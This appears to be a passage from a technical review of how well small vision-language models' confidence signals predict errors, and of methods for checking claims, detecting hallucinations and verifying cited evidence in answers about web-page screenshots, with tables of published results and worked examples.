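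The scoring of the follow-up replies is also coarse. The software looked for the letters "no" within the first 20 characters of the reply, so "Yes, it is not shown" would count as a correct "no". A model that tends to answer in full sentences could score higher because of this.

The VQAv2 scoring has a similar weakness. It counts a reply as right if the reply contains the reference answer, even as part of another word. If the reference is "no", the reply "It is not possible to tell" counts as right because "not" begins with "no". Some of the accuracy on yes-or-no questions may therefore come from replies that don't answer the question.

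#### What the comparison can't separate

The two models differ in size, design and compression, and Erol warns that the study can't show which of these caused the differences in results. To try to separate them, Erol blurred 100 photographs that SmolVLM2 and the compressed Qwen had both handled correctly. Each model got three of the blurred photographs wrong. An uncompressed copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97 right both with and without blur, which Erol takes as a sign that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur. But both copies scored 97% on the blurred photographs, and the compressed one started at 100% only because Erol had selected photographs that it got right.

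Erol also incorrectly describes SmolVLM2-500M as a 400-million-parameter image encoder with a 135-million-parameter language model. Marafioti and colleagues give the sizes as 93 million and 360 million, and they found that pairing a large encoder with their 135-million-parameter language model made performance worse. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but it weakens Erol's suggestion that a 135-million-parameter language model overrode what the image showed.

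### Confidence on screenshots and documents

The closest evidence for small models on screenshots comes from tests of locating elements. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) tested one small and five mid-sized models on high-resolution screenshots of professional desktop software. For four of the models, it compared token confidence with how widely the model's clicks were spread when it was asked for the same element ten times, with some randomness in its answers.

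| Model | AUROC, token confidence | AUROC, spread of ten clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-3B (small) | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Token confidence predicted the small model's errors clearly better than chance, though its score was well below the 0.95 for Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs. Repeating the request worked better than token confidence for every model but required ten more runs per click.

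Wang and colleagues also have a more careful way of choosing a threshold than fixing the share of questions to answer. The user sets a limit on the share of accepted clicks that may be wrong. The software then tries different thresholds on examples with known answers and, for each threshold, calculates an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for the sample size. It picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the limit. If new requests resemble the examples, the error rate should stay below the limit with 95% confidence.

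However, no threshold can make a weak confidence signal precise. The strictest error limit in the main results is 34%, so about a third of the accepted clicks could still be wrong. Sending Holo1.5-3B's uncertain cases to Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy from 45.5% to 53.4%. Gemini alone scored 53.3%, so using the small model first avoided some calls to Gemini but added almost nothing to accuracy.

#### Training a model to state its confidence

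Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to give a confidence figure with each click. One part of the training reward was

R = 1 − (ĉ − C)²

where ĉ is the stated confidence and C is a target. The target is highest at the centre of the requested element, lower towards its edges and 0 outside it. When the researchers used this reward alone, the model learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0. Its confidence was then accurate, but only 2.1% of its clicks were. They prevented this by also rewarding correct clicks.

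On professional desktop screenshots, three existing models of around 7 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.48 and 0.63, compared with 0.25 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Much of that improvement probably came from more accurate clicks. The starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an accuracy of 26.8% and a calibration error of 0.63, which implies an average confidence of about 0.90 if it was overconfident throughout. At that confidence, raising accuracy to the trained model's 48.2% would by itself have reduced the error to about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version but report calibration only for the larger one.

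*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to describe the image and state its confidence in that description, then reason about the question and state its confidence in the reasoning. It combines the two figures with a harmonic mean, so a low figure for either pulls the result down. On the example page, a model might state 0.3 confidence in its reading of the byline and 0.9 in its reasoning that a byline names the author, which would combine to 0.45.

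The confidence figures may depend little on what the model wrote before them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of that text for the mid-sized Qwen3-VL-8B and measured how much the model's probabilities for each possible confidence figure changed. For confidence in the visual description, the probabilities changed little in about 64–73% of cases before training with VL-Calibration and about 70–79% after it. A model trained this way might give the same figure whether it had written "the byline reads Ana Ruiz" or "the byline is too blurred to read".

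#### Free-form answers about images with text

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying web-page question answering, though not with small models. One of their datasets contains charts, maps and web pages. They removed its multiple-choice options and had the mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer in its own words. They then used different signals to decide whether to accept or reject each answer, and counted a decision as correct if it accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

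| Signal | Correct decisions | If it had accepted every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 66.7% | 50% |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 65.4% | 50% |
| Agreement among five answers | 63.6% | 50% |
| Classifiers trained on the model's activations | 76.3% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from two of the published measures. It suggests that the methods didn't all judge the same set of answers, since 50% of answers were right in some rows and 58% in the other. The trained classifiers gained about 18 points over accepting every answer, and token confidence gained about 17, so the classifiers' lead is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

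Stated confidence did almost as well as token confidence here, unlike in Ferdous's tests. With Gemma 3 12B, a larger model, only 49.6% of decisions based on stated confidence were correct, compared with 65.6% of those based on token confidence. Yao and colleagues don't give separate results for web pages.

The classifiers also depended heavily on their training data. Those trained on charts, maps and web pages were right in only 54% of decisions on the other three datasets, which included video and photographs with text. Agreement among five answers, which needed no such training, reached 68% on the same three datasets. A tester who trained classifiers on one kind of screenshot would have to recheck them on any other kind.

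The most relevant result for small models on open answers comes from medical images. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.69 for the token confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers then hid the 10% of visual tokens that seemed to matter most to each word and recalculated the probabilities. The AUROC fell to 0.57, compared with 0.63 when they hid the same number of tokens at random. Token confidence evidently reflects the image to some extent, and it becomes less reliable when important details are missing.

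### What carries over to web pages?

None of these studies measures a small model's confidence in free-form answers about web pages, and none tests the small models released in 2026. Ferdous's main finding is that token confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. It is reasonable to expect the same on web pages, because several studies with different images had similar results. The very high AUROC figures are much less likely to be repeated there.

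Food photographs are a poor substitute for text when testing the effect of blur. Qwen2-VL-2B still recognised 92% of the dishes after Ferdous shrank the photographs to 15% of their size and enlarged them again. Doing the same to a web page would reduce 16-pixel text to 2.4 pixels, too small for anyone to read. A blurred byline is probably closer to the severe darkness test, which removed most of the useful detail but barely changed Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence.

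Multiple choice also makes token confidence easier to interpret. When a model has to copy one of four names, any uncertainty about the answer appears in that name's few tokens. A free-form answer can express the same fact in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that several wordings were likely, such as "wrote" and "is the author of". For a question about the author, averaging the probabilities of only the name's tokens would make more sense.

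High token confidence doesn't mean that an answer is grounded. Because of its language prior, a model could give every word of "Click Contact us in the top menu" a high probability without finding the link on the page. The same answer, with the same confidence, would be right on a site whose menu has that link, so a test that covered only such sites would make token confidence look more reliable than it is.

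## How can each claim in a free-form answer be checked?

An answer about a web page can contain a true statement, a wrong name and an invented link. Checking each claim separately shows which parts are wrong, which a single grade or confidence score for the whole answer can't do.

### Checking one answer step by step

Suppose a model gives this constructed answer about the example page: "The article came out on 14 October 2026. Ana Torres wrote it, and you can reach the newspaper through Contact us in the top menu." A person or a program can check it in four steps:

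1. Split the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own, and replace words such as "it" with what they refer to.
2. Find the part of the screenshot that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, as contradicted (the screenshot shows something else) or as absent (the screenshot doesn't show what the claim describes).
4. Combine the labels.

| Claim | What the screenshot shows | Label |
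|---|---|---|
| The article came out on 14 October 2026 | The same date | Supported |
| Ana Torres wrote the article | A byline that reads "Ana Ruiz" | Contradicted (misattributed name) |
| The top menu has a Contact us link | News, Sport, Culture, Subscribe | Absent (invented navigation target) |

The answer as a whole is ungrounded. A tester can also report the share of supported claims, here one in three, but that share depends on how the checker splits the answer. If the checker splits "Ana Torres wrote the article" into "the page names Ana Torres" and "she wrote the article", the share rises to two in four. A model could also raise its share by adding obvious claims, such as that the page has a menu. Counting the errors of each kind avoids both problems.

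Hedged non-answers need a separate count, because "It appears to be recent" would score 100%.

*From Scenes to Elements* (2026) defines an unsupported claim rate as the share of sentences, not individual claims, in a model's output that no element of the image supports. For the mid-sized Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was 94% in one setting and 78% in another. Even the best configuration left more than half of the sentences unsupported. Sentences are easier to count than claims, but a single sentence can mix true and false claims. For example, "Ana Torres wrote the article on 14 October" might count as supported because the date is correct, even if the name is wrong.

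### What the page's code can add

Testing software can save a page's code along with the screenshot. For each element, it can record the text, the address behind a link and the rectangle the element occupies in the window. To check the claim about "Contact us", the software would look for a link with that or a similar label.

Names take more work to check. The software would find "Ana Torres" on the example page, but it would also have to detect that the name comes before "transport chief" and that the byline has a different name.

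The code also differs from what a person sees, which can lead a simple search to the wrong label:

| In the code | In the screenshot | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A "Contact us" item in a menu that appears only on phones | Nothing | Accepting an invented link |
| A contact link in the footer, far below the window | Nothing | Accepting an invented link |
| A paragraph behind a cookie notice | The notice | Accepting a claim about text that nobody can see |
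| A picture with a headline drawn into it | Readable words | Rejecting a correct quotation |
| The address behind "Subscribe" | Only the label | Accepting a lucky guess about the destination |

Software can prevent most of these mistakes by keeping only elements that are inside the window, not hidden by the page's styling and not covered by anything else. It can also use text recognition to find words inside pictures. The tester should save the page's code and the screenshot at the same moment, because some pages change their headlines every few seconds.

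Code is also a poor record of appearance. Jin and colleagues point out that it fails to capture icons and screen layout. If the code and the screenshot disagree, a person should decide from the screenshot.

WebSRC's path overlap score and VisualWebBench's link task, both described earlier, use a page's code or behaviour, but neither splits a free-form answer into claims.

### Can software mark the unsupported words?

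In SHROOM-Visions 2026, a competition in detecting hallucinations, 27 teams competed to build systems that mark which characters in an answer are wrong and name the kind of error. The images were photographs, not web pages, and the answers came from people or from mid-sized and larger models.

The dataset has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian, and Vázquez and colleagues kept about 4,900 of them for the final test. The test includes 1,600 answers with deliberate errors, of which people wrote 400 and the rest are translations of those. Three annotators marked nearly every answer.

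One of the scores, overlap, is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. A character counts as marked by the annotators if at least one of them marked it. In the constructed answer, annotators would probably mark "Torres" and "Contact us", a total of 16 characters. A system that marked only "Ana Torres" would share 6 of the 20 characters marked by either, for an overlap of 0.3.

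#### How well did annotators agree?

Mickus and colleagues found that, on answers written by models, the average overlap between two annotators ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. When all the annotators agreed that an answer contained a hallucination, their agreement on its type was 0.43 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.63 for answers written by people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the annotators disagree, no system can match all of them perfectly.

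#### The best systems

The competition also scored rank correlation, which compares the probability a system gives each character with the share of annotators who marked it. A stricter version calculates the correlation separately for each category of error. These are the best scores in each language, not always from the same system:

| Language | Correlation | Correlation by category | Overlap | Overlap if a system marks nothing |
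|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A system that marks nothing gets full credit for every answer in which the annotators found no error. Across all languages, the systems left 35% of answers unmarked, while the annotators left 19%, so the systems missed many answers that contained errors.

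Small models worked to some extent as detectors. A system that used Qwen2-VL-2B reached a correlation of 0.41 in English, and one that used Qwen3.5-4B reached 0.42. In all four languages, another system, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got the same score it would have gotten by marking nothing.

Vázquez and colleagues warn that the ranking is unstable: the top English team could plausibly rank anywhere from 1st to 10th. But their uncertainty intervals look too wide. For the system that marked nothing in English, the published interval for overlap runs from 0.07 to 0.25. That system scores 1 on about 15.5% of the 1,201 answers and 0 on the rest, which gives an interval of only about 0.13 to 0.18. The leading systems may be easier to tell apart than the published ranks suggest.

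#### The hardest categories

The competition also reports how well systems found each kind of error, with F1 calculated over marked passages instead of words. These are the English results:

| Kind of error | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Misread text | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mischaracterization | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Invention | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Invented links and misattributed names therefore fall into two of the three hardest categories, which annotators themselves often confuse.

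#### HalluScope

*HalluScope* (2026) presents two detectors, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On MHALO, a benchmark for finding hallucinated passages, the 8B detector scored 64.0 on one F1 measure and 57.6 on another that uses overlap. It beat the best existing model, Gemini-3-Flash, by 4.7 and 9.0 points. The 4B detector also beat every existing model in the comparison.

Most of the improvement came from training, which raised the 8B model's score on the first measure from 36.9 to 64.0. A small specialised model can therefore compete with a much larger general one at this task. But the gains were largest on the parts of MHALO that test geometric and mathematical reasoning, so the training may not help a detector notice that a web page's menu has no Contact item.

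### How to test the judge

Instead of training a detector, a tester can ask a general model to judge the answers, but then needs to know how often the judge is wrong. In *HalluClear*, Jin and colleagues test the judges before they use them. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Experts label a set of agent responses, choosing from the eight kinds of hallucination described earlier or "no fatal hallucination".
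2. Candidate judges label the same responses. A judge's label counts as correct if it is one of the experts' labels for that response, and judges above a set accuracy qualify.
3. The qualified judges measure how often agents hallucinate on another set of requests.

The experts were the researchers themselves. Each judge sees the screenshot, the request, the agent's reasoning and action, and a reference answer, which the prompt describes as a guide and not the absolute truth. Three judges qualified:

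| Judge | Right about whether there is a hallucination | Right about its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 81.4% |
| Seed-1.8 | 78.7% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.0% | 60.0% |

The middle column is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that flagged every response would be right about 68% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that about that share of the responses contained a hallucination. GPT-4o, which was not part of the panel, scored 74.5%.

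The judges' accuracy also depended on who wrote the labels. On one annotator's cases, Gemini 3 Flash was right 90.7% of the time, but the other six candidate judges scored 57% to 63%. On another annotator's cases, those six scored 78% to 84%. Jin and colleagues say accuracy should ideally be consistent across annotators.

The annotators also revised the expert labels after reading the judges' reasoning. When several judges kept missing a case, the annotators could add or replace a label if they all agreed. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also made the labels more likely to match the judges' answers. A fresh set of cases, labelled by annotators who hadn't seen the judges' answers, would give a fairer estimate of the judges' accuracy.

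#### Measured hallucination rates

The qualified judges then assessed three mid-sized agents before and after extra training. The figures are the share of responses with a hallucination, on a set of error-prone requests:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58% → 25% | 57% → 25% | 57% → 26% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54% → 21% | 39% → 23% | 42% → 23% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% → 22% | 39% → 22% | 40% → 23% |

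Training on only 9,000 examples taught the agents to describe the screen, relate it to the task, decide what to do, act, and then check the action against their reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary training on example responses lowered the rate to 39%, and adding the structured reasoning lowered it to 29%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, lowered it further to 25%.

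The improvement was large under all three judges, but the exact rates are less certain. GUI-Owl's starting rate was 54% under one judge and 39% under another. If Jin and colleagues chose the error-prone requests because these agents had failed on them, some of the improvement would be due to that selection.

False alarms may account for much of the hallucination rate measured after training. Gemini 3 Flash's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 20% of the sound responses in the expert-labelled set. If it did the same on the later requests, it would flag about 20% of responses even from an agent that never hallucinated. Its false-alarm rate on those requests is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately kept sound actions in the expert-labelled set that differ from the reference answer, and those are easy to misjudge.

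A judge model that sees the image can also be unreliable. Mickus and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to label answers about photographs. For randomly chosen model answers, its label matched at least one annotator's only 46% to 57% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answer.

### What does a judge miss without the image?

A judge that sees only the question, the answer and a reference, as WebMMU's does, can't check details the reference leaves out, such as a Contact us link. It may also reject a correct answer that points to a second Subscribe button if the reference includes only the one in the menu.

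Some SHROOM-Visions teams built detectors that never saw the image, which gives a rough measure of how much the wording alone reveals. These are the correlations on the English test for one of them, L1cache, and for the best system of any kind on each set of answers:

| Answers | Marking nothing | Text-only detector | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen model answers | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
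| Answers people wrote with deliberate errors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The text-only detector came close to the best system on the model answers. It may have learned which phrases tend to accompany errors in these models' writing. It fell much further behind the best system on answers written by people, where the errors had to be plausible and discoverable from the image.

A text-only judge would probably have the same trouble with "Click Contact us in the top menu", because nothing in the sentence is suspicious.

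### Does the evidence match the answer?

Some tests require a model to show where its answer comes from, because it can reach the right answer by guessing or by using the wrong passage.

*CiteVQA* (2026) tests models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages each. A model must answer each question and mark its evidence with a box. The benchmark's score, strict attributed accuracy, is the share of questions for which both the answer and the cited region are correct. In tests of 20 models, many correct answers came with the wrong region.

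On the example page, the answer "Ana Ruiz" would earn a point only with a box around the byline, not around the quotation from Ana Torres. Abstentions need an additional rule. No single region proves that the page has no contact link, so a checker would have to search the whole screenshot.

#### A small model that can't point to its answer

In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025) tested the small SmolVLM-2.2B on invoices, forms, contracts and other documents. They used two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how similar the model's answer is to the reference, based on how many characters would have to change, and the second measures how much the model's box marking the answer's location overlaps the correct one.

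| Model and method | Answer similarity | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2.2B, question only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B, with an example reply | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B, with the positions of words on the page | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B, with a separate box predictor | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B, with a search of the page's text | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mid-sized Qwen model (7 billion), question only | 0.69 | 0.05 |
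| Claude Sonnet 4, question only | 0.74 | 0.03 |

SmolVLM's boxes were almost always in the wrong place, and the larger models did little better. But the prompt required coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a model that had learned another format could misplace the box even if it had found the answer. GPT-4V's scores on VisualWebBench also depended heavily on whether it had to write coordinates.

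The text search worked far better. Chen and colleagues searched for the model's answer in text that software had extracted from the page, and used the position of the match. This suits their dataset, where the answers appear word for word in the document. It would suit many web pages even better, because the page's code gives the exact text and its position.

But finding a name on the page doesn't show that the person has the role the model gave them. A search for "Ana Torres" would lead to the quotation, and a checker that accepted any match would pass the misattributed name. When the full answer had no match, Chen and colleagues searched for its first word, which is even riskier. If the model misspelled the name as "Ana Torrez", a search for "Ana" could lead to Ana Ruiz's byline and make the wrong answer look well supported.

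#### Finding the evidence automatically

*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) finds the source of each part of an answer in a long document from the attention weights of selected heads as the model reads the input, so the model doesn't have to write citations. It matched GPT-5.4 in accuracy and took as little as a seventh of the time needed to prompt the same base model for citations. Its benchmark includes labels for the correct evidence behind each part of an answer, and a claim-by-claim test of web pages would need similar labels.

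*DocAttriBench* (2026) describes a way to test whether a region really is the evidence for an answer. The researchers hid parts of document pages and measured how the probability of the answer changed for the mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

Δ = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | masked page) − (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | full page)

Here yₜ is token t of the answer and T is the number of tokens. Hiding everything outside the region should leave Δ near 0 if the region is sufficient, and hiding only the region should make Δ strongly negative if it is necessary.

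The average Δ was +0.06 when only the evidence was visible and −0.91 when only the evidence was hidden. A Δ of −0.91 means the typical probability of each token fell to about 40% of its original value. Hiding the evidence made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases.

The method could fail on a page that repeats the same information. If Ana Ruiz's name also appeared beside her photograph, hiding the byline might have little effect. The method also measures what the model relies on, not whether the answer is true. If the model wrongly answered "Ana Torres", hiding the quotation would probably lower that answer's probability too, which would show where the name came from. A checker would still have to read the quotation to see that it doesn't name her as the author.
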